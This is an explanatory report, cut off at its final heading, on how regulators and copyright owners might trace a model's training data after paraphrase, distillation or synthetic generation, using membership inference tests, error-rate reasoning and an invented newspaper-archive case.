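# Tracing where a model's training data came from after distillation, paraphrase or synthetic generation

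## How training data is transformed, and what a regulator may need to prove

The provenance of training data is where the data came from and what a developer did to it before training an artificial intelligence (AI) model on it. Copyright owners, privacy authorities, companies that sell access to models and security agencies all have reasons to ask about it. Provenance is simplest to show when a developer copied a text directly into the training set. It is harder to show if the developer first had another model rewrite the text, or trained on that model's answers, because the original never entered the training set. Whether an outsider can then establish the source is partly a technical question and partly a legal one.

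A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs passages through the model, checks what probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The penalty for each token is −log of the probability, so it is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. This first stage, called pretraining, covers trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example answers, and often go on to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at a task. The finished weights contain no list of the training texts, and whatever remains of any one article is a slight shift in the model's probabilities.

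A transformation is any step that changes source data (the original texts, images or records) before training. The three that matter most for provenance are paraphrase, distillation and synthetic generation. They overlap because a model's paraphrase is also synthetic data, as are the written answers that many distilled models train on.

### Paraphrase

Paraphrase keeps the content of a text and changes its wording. *Kimi K2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives ordinary reasons for doing this to training data. Good human text is scarce, and a model can't absorb a fact-heavy document in one pass. But many passes over the same wording cause overfitting, where the model fits those sentences at the expense of everything else. So the team cut documents into chunks, had a language model rewrite each chunk in varied styles, rejoined the chunks and checked that the meaning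 had survived. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an early version of the model scored 23.76 after ten passes over raw wiki text, 27.39 after ten passes over a single paraphrase, and 28.94 after one pass over ten different paraphrases. Paraphrase can apparently teach a model facts better than the original text does, while removing the wording that would identify the source.

Developers now routinely use models to rewrite web pages as training text, and they do so on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the American company Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web pages. The largest Trinity model was trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from applying five rewriting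 prompts to decent but not top-quality pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rewriting does not need a strong model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, for most prompts, using a model with more than 1 billion parameters to do the rewriting brought negligible gains, and 1 billion is tiny by current standards. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found much the same benefit across the model families used for rewriting.

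Developers commonly paraphrase text when preparing training data, so paraphrased text in a training set is no evidence that anyone meant to hide anything. This also helps a developer who does want to hide something, because paraphrasing for that purpose would look like ordinary data preparation.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two ways to do this require very different access to the teacher.

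A developer who holds the teacher's weights can read off its probabilities at each position in a text and train the student to match them. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines, for two distributions P and Q over a vocabulary of tokens v, as

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

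With P as the teacher and Q as the student, the sum is zero when the two agree on every token. The training loss in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) is the average of this quantity over all L positions in the text:

Loss = (1/L) · Σₖ KL(teacher at position k ‖ student at position k)

Suppose the text so far is "The bridge is", and the teacher gives "closed" 0.7, "open" 0.2 and "safe" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.10. Training lowers it by moving the student's probability from "open" to "closed". *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used this method on 1 trillion tokens for its Lightning model. At each position, NVIDIA kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens and grouped the rest into one entry. The KL divergence had a weight of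 0.9 in the training loss, and the ordinary next-token loss had a weight of 0.1.

The second way needs only the teacher's written answers, which any customer can collect. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows that it is a sampled version of the first. The KL divergence splits into Σ P·log P minus Σ P·log Q. The student doesn't affect the first sum, so training can ignore it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average of −log Q over the tokens the teacher might write. A developer can estimate that average by letting the teacher write a token and computing −log Q for it, which is the ordinary next-token loss. The code that distils a teacher's answers can therefore be identical to the code that trains on any other text, in which case an investigator can tell the two apart only by where the files came from.

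DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained student models on written answers in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples, so each student's base model came from one company and its teacher from another.

### Synthetic generation

A developer can also have a model write new material, either from a source text or from a prompt alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) makes a similar distinction between rephrased web documents and "pure" synthetic text in the style of a textbook. When the prompt includes a source text, a record could in principle link that text to the output. With a prompt alone, the only earlier source is the generating model's own training data.

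A small source can produce a much larger training set. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes a seed corpus of about 80 million tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers expanded it into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, and trained a family of models only on this material.

Some data falls between the two kinds. For one part of its corpus, NVIDIA gave a Qwen model scientific passages and asked it to write a hard question inspired by each one that could be answered without the passage. The model then answered its own questions with the passages removed, and NVIDIA filtered the answers to take out "model-specific idiosyncrasies". *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 4.3 million of these examples. Each began with a passage, though the passage may have contributed little beyond a topic, and the filter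 probably removed some of the quirks that an outsider could have used to recognise the Qwen model.

Other developers then train on datasets like these. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists NVIDIA code datasets among the model's training data, with labels such as "synthetic-rewriting" and "synthetic-transpilation" (translation from one programming language to another). NVIDIA had made that kind of data by running public code from GitHub through a Qwen model. A programmer whose work ended up in the German-English model would have to trace it back through two other companies, even though neither was hiding anything.

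### A running case

In an invented example, a newspaper keeps a paid archive. Developer A copies it, has a model paraphrase every article, and trains a large model, the teacher, on the paraphrases. Developer B asks the teacher several hundred thousand questions and trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers.

One sentence in the archive reads, "The council closed the Marlow Street bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports." The paraphrase reads, "Officials shut the crossing at Marlow Street on Tuesday when an inspection revealed damage to two supports," and shares no more than two consecutive words with the original. When asked why the crossing closed, the teacher model outputs, "Because inspectors found structural damage," and the student model trains on that answer.

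The timber trade has had a similar problem for much longer. In one form of timber laundering, a logger fells a tree in a protected forest, a mill peels the log into veneer, a factory glues veneers from many logs into plywood, and an exporter ships the plywood under papers that name another country of origin. The log corresponds to the archive, the veneer to the paraphrase, the plywood to the teacher's answers, which also draw on many sources, and the relabelled export to the student and whatever Developer B declares about it. Governments have tried laboratory tests on finished wood and laws that require traders to find out where it came from. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to models, because plywood still contains wood from the tree, while the student's training set contains none of the archive's sentences.

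### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains that a model "was trained on" the archive could mean any of four things, and in the running case the answer depends on which one they mean.

| Claim | Developer A's teacher | Developer B's student |
|---|---|---|
| The archive's articles were in the training set | No | No |
| The archive lay upstream of the training set | Yes, one transformation back | Yes, two transformations back |
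| Another model supplied the training text | Yes, the paraphrasing model | Yes, the teacher |
| The declaration "we did not train on the archive" is true | Yes, to the letter | Yes, to the letter |

Copyright disputes have mostly concerned whether a work was in the training set, which researchers test statistically using membership inference. As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). A federal appeals court did rule against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, holding that training on another company's editorial work was not fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and Law360's *3rd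 Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

Proving that a source was upstream can matter even when the work itself never reached the training set, because Developer A had to copy the archive in order to paraphrase it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* recounts that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about books, analysed training separately from the company's storage of pirated copies. How a developer acquired its material can therefore be a separate legal issue. Personal data raises both claims too. If an article names a patient and a diagnosis, a paraphrase that keeps both is still information about that patient. The source is hard to prove because facts, unlike sentences, usually have many sources. If a student model correctly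 states why the bridge closed, the information might have come from the archive, a rival newspaper or the council's own notice.

The teacher model's identity matters mainly for contracts and security. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that, under NVIDIA's terms for one synthetic dataset, any distributed model trained on the data is subject to the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because models from those families wrote the examples. For security, a government may want to know whether a rival has copied a restricted model's abilities, or whether a student model has picked up its teacher's faults. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA found that some teachers occasionally produced answers that promoted nationalistic narratives, and used keyword filters to remove them. A developer who didn't know which model was the teacher would have been unlikely to look for such answers.

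Whether a declaration is true is a separate question, and it becomes a legal one where the law requires developers to disclose their sources. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that the company used no synthetic data from language models in pretraining and no distillation from third-party models. The company withholds its full list of datasets and providers for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. That is no reason to disbelieve the declaration, but it means outsiders can't check it against the list. In the running case, a declaration can be literally true and still mislead, so a regulator has to ask about upstream sources as well as the contents of the training set.

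### What an examiner can see

With the least access, an examiner can only ask the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. With access to token probabilities, the examiner can also submit an article and measure how probable each word is under the model. This is far more informative than the answers alone, though commercial providers often limit or withhold these probabilities. With the weights, an examiner can generate answers and compute probabilities without limit, study the model's internal workings, and train copies of it for comparison.

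Internal records are evidence of what the developer did, not of how the model behaves. They include the datasets, the prompts that produced the paraphrases, the logs of training runs and the invoices. Some developers keep good records. NVIDIA attached source information to the translated documents it kept, "for traceability", according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a sealed training set of 806 files, each with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that a file is the one the developer recorded, but not where its text came from. A company's records also tend to cover only its own work. In the running case, Developer B's files would lead an examiner to the teacher model, but Developer A would hold the paraphrasing prompts.

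### Reading a test result

Tests on a finished model produce scores, which mean little without the test's error rates. Suppose a test scores ten articles, and a higher score is stronger evidence that an article was in the model's training set. The five articles that were in the training set score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the five that were not score 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0.

If the examiner flags every score of 6 or more, the test correctly flags three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false positive but cuts the true positive rate to 40%. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The member scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.80, compared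 with 0.50 for guessing. Researchers like the AUC because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. But it can make a test look better suited to supporting an accusation than it is, because it includes performance at false positive rates that no court would accept.

For a single disputed article, the p-value is the probability that a non-member, an article that wasn't in the training set, would score at least as high. Suppose the disputed article scores 6. The usual estimate includes it with the five non-members, and two of those six scores are 6 or higher, so p is 0.33, which is very weak evidence. With only five non-members, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. To reach a p-value of 0.01, the examiner needs at least 99 articles that resemble the disputed one and certainly weren't in the training set, and these are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public web.

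The probability that a developer is innocent depends partly on how common the conduct is, so a p-value alone cannot give it. If a regulator applies a test with a 60% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate to 100 developers, five of whom used the archive, it will on average correctly flag three and wrongly flag 19.

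## Testing a model for a text that was paraphrased before training

In the running case, the newspaper has its own articles but can't see Developer A's training set. The obvious test is membership inference. Training raises the probability that a model gives to its training texts, so those texts should score higher than similar texts it didn't train on. Developer A's teacher is easier to test than Developer B's student, because the student didn't train even on the paraphrases.

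### How the tests work

The simplest version is the loss test. The examiner runs the article through the model, reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and averages the penalties over all N tokens:

Loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

A low loss counts as evidence that a passage was in the training data. Suppose the disputed passage is "inspectors found cracks in two", each word is one token, and the model gives the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the penalties are 2.30, 0.22, 1.61, 0.11 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 0.99.

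A predictable sentence gets a low loss from almost any model, whether or not it was in the training set. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) lists several corrections for this. One, Min-K%, averages over only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, because an unfamiliar passage usually contains at least a few words that the model rates as very unlikely. With k set to 40, the examiner would average only "inspectors" and "cracks" and get 1.96.

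The ratio test compares the disputed model with a reference model, which the examiner assumes has not seen the disputed data. Suppose the reference model gives "inspectors" 0.05 and "cracks" 0.1, and agrees with the disputed model on the other three words. Its loss is 1.26, which is 0.28 higher than the disputed model's. Over five tokens, the disputed model therefore gives the passage four times the probability that the reference model does. The predictable words cancel out. But the test depends on the assumption about the reference model, and Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, point out that it is difficult to tell whether the reference model has memorised the text too.

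None of these scores has a natural threshold. The threshold depends on the non-members the examiner uses for comparison, and poorly chosen non-members can make a useless test look good.

### Misleading comparisons

Researchers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they often guess from a text's date whether it was in the training data. Hallinan and colleagues describe a benchmark, WikiMIA, in which the members are Wikipedia text from before 2017 and the non-members come from articles written after 2023. Because the two groups cover different events in different words, a test can separate them without detecting membership. Sometimes a simple count of the words can separate them without access to the model.

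To reduce this problem, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles. Yin and colleagues ran the loss test and Min-K% on it and got AUCs of 0.46 and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The same tests reached 0.61 and 0.63 on a benchmark whose non-members were all books published after 2023. Dates probably don't explain the whole gap, because the two experiments used different models and two versions of one article share a lot of text.

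Text that a model saw only once is hard to detect even with a fair comparison. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) evaluates LiRA, a compute-intensive test that compares the disputed model's score with scores from many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size when models made a single pass over their training data. Pretraining usually covers each text about once, so one article shifts the weights slightly and trillions of other tokens then shift them again. Fine-tuning uses far less text, often over several passes, and leaves a stronger trace. Some newer tests are built for fine-tuned models. The test in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) takes the tokens that a fine-tuned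 model still predicts wrongly and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the pretrained version's.

Other sites republish news articles with small changes, which further complicates testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, took 200 articles with such near-copies and fine-tuned 128 copies of a small model on varying subsets. LiRA, calibrated to a false positive rate of 1%, wrongly flagged an article 99.7% of the time when the model had trained on a near-copy but not on the article itself. Removing near-duplicates with standard software and retraining didn't solve this, because enough similar text survived the filter.

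Liu and colleagues used the plain loss score with a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, and found that near-copies triggered a positive result 88% of the time and reworded paraphrases only 10%. Heavier fine-tuning increased the effect of paraphrases. A positive result is therefore evidence that the model trained on something worded like the article, which could be a syndicated copy the developer got elsewhere. Developer A's paraphrases mostly aren't worded like the articles, so the newspaper's test might well come back negative.

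### How much signal survives paraphrase

Paraphrasing a text before training can greatly weaken a test that uses the original. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, fine-tuned one model on Wikipedia articles and another on versions rewritten in a lyrical style, then tested both with the original articles. The loss test had an AUC of 1.00 on the first model and 0.54 on the second. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 100% of members on the first model and 4% on the second, which is no better than flagging articles at random.

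Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough experiment on this question in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They frame it as a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor alleges that the developer trained on a particular text, and can query the model and see its token probabilities. The developer may have paraphrased the text before training. The judge can't see the training data and must set a threshold above which a test score counts as proof that the text was in it. Ertan and colleagues argue that the test is reliable evidence only if a rewrite that preserves the text's meaning doesn't change the verdict. They don't think disclosing the dataset would settle the dispute, because the developer could leave things out or hand over a transformed version.

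The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on text from five datasets: arXiv (scientific preprints), PubMed, Wikipedia, Hacker News and Pile-CC (general web pages). They trained some models on the original text, some on a paraphrase, and others on a paraphrase without the document's structure or its names, numbers and dates. Three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) each wrote paraphrases, and the team trained separate models on each set of paraphrases and averaged the results. The tests always used the original text.

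The nine tests were the three described above, five variants of them, and a control that uses only the words in the texts, without querying the model. The control's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53, so differences in vocabulary between members and non-members can't explain the other results. The averages below cover the other eight tests, and each range spans the five datasets. LoRA fine-tuning saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

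| Average over eight tests | Original text | Paraphrase | Paraphrase, facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA: AUC | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
| LoRA: true positives at 1% false positives | 4–6% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Full fine-tuning: AUC | 0.96–0.97 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning: true positives at 1% false positives | 95% | 18–43% | 4–15% |

Under LoRA, the tests were weak even on the original text, and paraphrase removed most of the little signal they found. Under full fine-tuning, much of the signal remained after paraphrase. Ertan and colleagues describe the remaining AUC as 0.7 to 0.8, "substantially above chance", but argue that paraphrase shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unstable. Most of the signal seems to come from wording. When the team deleted the facts but kept the original wording, the average AUC under full fine-tuning fell only to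 between 0.91 and 0.95.

A developer would have little reason to paraphrase if it ruined the model, so the team also checked whether the models were still useful. Three language models graded answers to 325 questions per dataset on a scale of 0 to 100. Models trained with LoRA on the original text averaged 49.5, those trained on paraphrases 52.8, and those trained on paraphrases without facts 49.1. The base model scored about 47 without fine-tuning, which leaves little room to detect a loss and weakens this evidence. On Hacker News, the models trained on paraphrases without facts scored 39.3, below the base model's 42.1. The evidence that paraphrase preserves usefulness is therefore stronger when the facts are kept, and it fits Moonshot's finding that paraphrases can teach facts better than repetition does.

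Some earlier results overstated the effect of paraphrase. Ertan and colleagues tried to reproduce SOFT, a 2025 method that had appeared to reduce the tests to chance, and found that its published code ran the tests on the original pretrained model instead of the fine-tuned one. The scores would therefore have been near chance whether or not the method worked. With the code corrected, SOFT reduced the signal less than their own paraphrases did.

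### What a positive result is worth

An AUC doesn't tell a judge how likely it is that the developer used the article. For that, the judge needs some prior odds, which the test result then multiplies:

odds after a positive result = prior odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio test was the strongest of the nine. On arXiv text under LoRA, at a 1% false positive rate, it identified 20% of members when the model had trained on the original text, 7.7% after paraphrase and 1.3% after paraphrase with facts removed. If the judge starts from a 50% probability of membership, a positive result raises it to about 95%, 89% and 57%, respectively.

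The 89% applies only when the test gives a positive result, which after paraphrase happens for only one member in thirteen. A negative result is a very weak defence, since it lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%. The starting probability also matters greatly. If the judge thinks that only 5% of developers used the archive, a positive result gives probabilities of about 51%, 29% and 6%.

These figures are specific to LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, the same test on the same dataset identified 100%, 89.3% and 49.7% of members, and a positive result raises the probability of membership from 50% to 98% or more in all three cases. The training method therefore mattered more in these tests than whether the text was paraphrased, and an outside examiner may not know either one. Developer A's case could be harder than both LoRA and full fine-tuning if it used the paraphrases in pretraining and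 trained on them only once.

This also assumes that the false positive rate is 1%. Ertan and colleagues warn that a threshold set on one kind of text may not hold for another. If the true rate were 5%, the 89% would fall to 61%.

### Stronger tests

A newspaper can pool evidence from thousands of articles. Dataset inference, which researchers adapted to language models in 2024, combines many weak signals to test whether a whole collection was in the training set. Suppose membership shifts an article's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. For single articles, that gives an AUC of about 0.53, which is useless as evidence. But if the newspaper compares 2,500 archive articles with 2,500 similar articles from outside the training set, the gap between the averages is about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about twice in 10,000 tries.

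This could matter for paraphrase, because the average AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 for LoRA models trained on paraphrases without facts are about that weak. Ertan and colleagues treat dataset inference as a separate problem and didn't test it, so it is unclear whether pooling would work on paraphrased text. Pooling also magnifies any other difference between the two groups. If the comparison articles were slightly newer, the test could strongly suggest that a developer had trained on the newspaper's articles when it hadn't. To avoid this, the newspaper would need thousands of comparison articles from the same period and desks, all of them texts that no developer could have obtained, such as unpublished drafts.

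In verbatim extraction, the examiner gives the model the opening of an article and checks whether it produces the rest. A long exact match is persuasive because a model is unlikely to reproduce a text it never saw, and the test needs no token probabilities. Hallinan and colleagues extended the idea to partial matches by sampling many continuations and measuring how much of the real text they cover. On WikiMIA, with its problem of dates, this gave an AUC of 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5, against 0.55 for an earlier test that also used only the model's answers. GPT-4o was more resistant than the older models. However, extraction finds only texts that a model has memorised well. Developer A's teacher had no chance to memorise the newspaper's sentences, so at best it would produce the paraphrase.

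An examiner with access to the weights can run a better test. Yin and colleagues take a copy of the model and use reinforcement learning to reward it for reconstructing the disputed texts from their openings. Texts from the training set should become easier to reconstruct than others. Their cleanest experiment used olympiad mathematics problems split at random into members and non-members, so the test couldn't tell them apart by date. The method's AUC was 0.71 when the tested text matched the training text and 0.69 when one was a paraphrase of the other. The AUC of a loss test with a reference model fell from 0.70 to 0.60. This suggests that the weights hold traces of a paraphrased text that the ordinary tests miss. However, the team doesn't report true positive rates at a low false positive rate, so nobody can yet calculate the odds as above.

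The newspaper could also guess how the developer rewrote its articles. Li and colleagues have an auxiliary language model rewrite article openings in 23 styles, such as lyrics or instructions, to find which style the disputed model continues most confidently. They refine the best candidate, rewrite both the disputed articles and a comparison set in that style, and run the ordinary tests on the results. For a model trained on Wikipedia text rewritten in styles outside the 23, this raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.63 to 0.76. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of members the test caught rose from 9% to 23%. On Hacker News, that share rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%.

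The search keeps whichever rewriting best separates the two sets of articles, so it could find a difference by luck. Li and colleagues tested a control model that had trained on neither the articles nor any rewriting of them, and the scores stayed near chance. A court would still be right to ask the newspaper to choose the rewriting using half of its articles and run the test on the other half.

### Original or rewritten

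A regulator may know that an example was in the training set and want to know whether it was rewritten first. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Provenance Inference*, study this for fine-tuning data in which a language model rewrote some of the prompts and left the answers unchanged. They fine-tune a second model from the same base on a mixture where they know which prompts were rewritten. They then train a classifier to distinguish rewritten prompts from original ones using that model's token probabilities on the answers, and apply the classifier to the disputed model.

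Across six models and two rewriting models, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.71, and the classifier caught 13% to 22% of rewritten prompts at a 1% false positive rate. It worked about as well when the disputed text had been rewritten by a different model from the one used for the classifier's training data. If the odds were even beforehand, a positive result would raise the probability that the model was trained on a paraphrase of the text to between 93% and 96%. But one of the two datasets, HumanEval, has only 164 coding problems, so a 1% false positive rate there corresponds to a few cases at most.

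If an examiner has the base model and detailed token probabilities, the test might help check a developer's account of how it prepared its data. It couldn't establish that Developer A used the archive, because it assumes that the example was in the training set in one form or the other.

### Testing for meaning instead of wording

A test based on meaning should still work after paraphrase if the paraphrase preserves meaning. Ertan and colleagues suggest developing such tests, including ones that combine scores from many paraphrases of the suspect text. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether a model trained on information about a particular person or organisation, rather than on a particular text. They give the model a few clues, question it using strategies borrowed from investigative interviewing, and have a classifier judge membership from how similar the answers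 are in meaning. The AUC reached 0.97 for people and was lower for organisations.

The theory behind this test assumes that a model can't produce true facts about someone absent from its training data, but a model can guess some facts, such as nationality from a name. Tests that count similar texts as members can also be manipulated. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can tamper with the training data can push such tests well below chance, and it derives a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to tampering.

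More basically, shared facts don't prove copying, since Developer A's teacher could have trained on the council's notice about the bridge instead. This may not matter much to a privacy regulator, because a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis is a problem whichever document the diagnosis came from. But the newspaper has to show that the information came from its archive, and copyright generally protects how a work expresses facts, not the facts themselves.

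A detail that appears in only one source can help identify that source. Suppose a council's notice listed three cracked supports and only one newspaper reported two. A model that repeatedly answers "two" has probably trained on something derived from the newspaper's report. The mistake would survive a faithful paraphrase, but not one that left out the numbers. A publisher can also plant such details in its text on purpose.

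## What a distilled model keeps of its teacher's training data

In the running case, Developer B's student trained only on the teacher's answers, so anything it kept from the archive had to pass through them. If the teacher memorised a sentence and wrote it out in an answer, the student could learn it word for word. More often, the student probably just becomes slightly more likely to produce the kind of text its teacher trained on.

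Many distillation experiments don't match this case, because the student trains on the same texts as its teacher and only the training target differs. Any trace of a text in the student could come from the text itself rather than from the teacher.

### When the student trains on the same texts

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, as the teacher and fine-tuned it on one million passages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia on the same passages. They trained the baseline in the ordinary way and the student on the teacher's probabilities. They measured memorisation by verbatim extraction, counting a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens and always choosing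 the most probable next token, reproduced the following 50 exactly.

The team repeated the experiment with two other datasets and two other model families:

| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, WikiText | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, Nemotron-CC-v2 (synthetic) | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
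| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The student always memorised less than the baseline, even though it was better at predicting new text on FineWeb. Borkar and colleagues attribute the lower memorisation to the training target. Ordinary training rewards only the token that came next, which pushes a small model to memorise passages it can't otherwise predict, whereas a distilled student can stay uncertain about them. An early check on pretraining, in which the student was again trained on the same texts as the teacher, gave a similar result. The memorisation rates were 1.57% for the teacher, 0.27% for the baseline and 0.06% for the student.

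For provenance, the most useful passages are those that the teacher memorised and the baseline didn't, because a student that reproduces one of them more plausibly got it from the teacher. With Pythia on FineWeb, the student memorised 18 of these 1,955 passages, or 0.9%, though the paper's introduction says that it inherited 2% of the teacher's memorisation. An appendix gives 9% for Pythia on WikiText, 13% for OLMo-2 and 27% for Qwen-3, but as shares of what the student memorised, not of what the teacher did. On that basis, the 18 passages are 2.5% of the student's 706. For Qwen-3, 27% is roughly 700 passages, which is less than 3% of the at least 26,000 that the teacher memorised and the baseline didn't.

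Most of the passages the Pythia student memorised would be poor evidence of where its training data came from. Both the teacher and the baseline had memorised 676 of the 706, and these tended to be predictable, repetitive texts, which a model can more easily complete without having seen them.

The team also tried distillation from written answers, in which the teacher completed each passage from its first 50 tokens and a new student trained on the result. This student also memorised 0.07% of passages, but it inherited 50 of the 1,955 instead of 18, which Borkar and colleagues report as a 2.7-fold increase. Its training method was closer to Developer B's, though it still saw the real opening of every passage. When the teacher had memorised a passage, it reproduced the original text, so the student trained on that text word for word but still rarely memorised it.

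In a further experiment, closer to the running case, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 memorised passages from the distillation data and trained another student on the same teacher's probabilities. That student memorised four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher had trained on all 706 and memorised nearly all of them, but apparently none reached the student through the teacher's probabilities on other web text. Asking a student to complete the newspaper's articles would therefore probably reveal very little. Developer B's questions might draw out more of the archive than unrelated web pages would, but this experiment didn't test that.

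### When the student sees half of each record

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that student models memorised more of the original translations than baseline models of the same size that were trained on them directly. They trained teachers on between 12 million and 48 million sentence pairs, then trained smaller students on the same source sentences, paired with the teacher's translations instead of the originals.

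The students reproduced the original translations word for word 3.4% more often than the baselines did. Dankers and Raunak also measured how many of these exact matches a model could produce from at most three-quarters of the source sentence. In one example, the student was given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", without the words for football, and still produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". This kind of memorisation was 57% higher in students than in baselines.

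However, the teachers' translations exactly matched the originals 18.4% of the time, so those originals did enter the students' training data. This probably explains much of the difference from Borkar and colleagues' results. A short sentence has only a few natural translations, while a web page can continue in many ways. The Pythia teacher reproduced only 0.33% of its passages. How much text a student inherits seems to depend heavily on how often the teacher's outputs repeat its training data.

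A student can also keep evidence that a record was used without being able to reproduce it. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt at a problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. Only the teacher saw a reference answer. A hospital might train a model this way, with confidential notes as the reference answers.

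Ordinary membership inference, which mostly scores the reference answer, was weak. Lu and colleagues had the student write eight new attempts at each problem, then scored every token under the student and under eight reference models trained without the disputed records. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest probability from any reference model is 0.3, the gap is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. The test averages these gaps, giving little weight to negative ones. Only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap in the mathematics experiment they examined, so a plain average over all tokens could easily hide the signal.

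Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or code, the new test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing test on each student. Most of the improvement came from scoring the new attempts, since existing tests reached 0.826 when the team applied them to the same text. At a 1% false positive rate, the new test identified between 21% and 74% of members, and 47% on average. At that average rate, a positive result would raise the probability of membership from 50% to about 98%.

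This is strong evidence by the standards of these tests, but a newspaper would struggle to obtain it. The examiner needs the disputed records, the student's original base model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data to train reference models on. The examiner can relax some of these requirements. A version that uses only the student's written output had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85, and reference models trained on a different mathematics dataset gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.88.

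The result also doesn't show how much of the signal came through the teacher. The student trained on the members' problems but not the non-members', so some of the signal may come from the problems rather than the hidden answers. The result is good evidence that a developer used a record in distillation, but weaker evidence that traces of a teacher's earlier training data survive in its student.

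### When the student never sees the source

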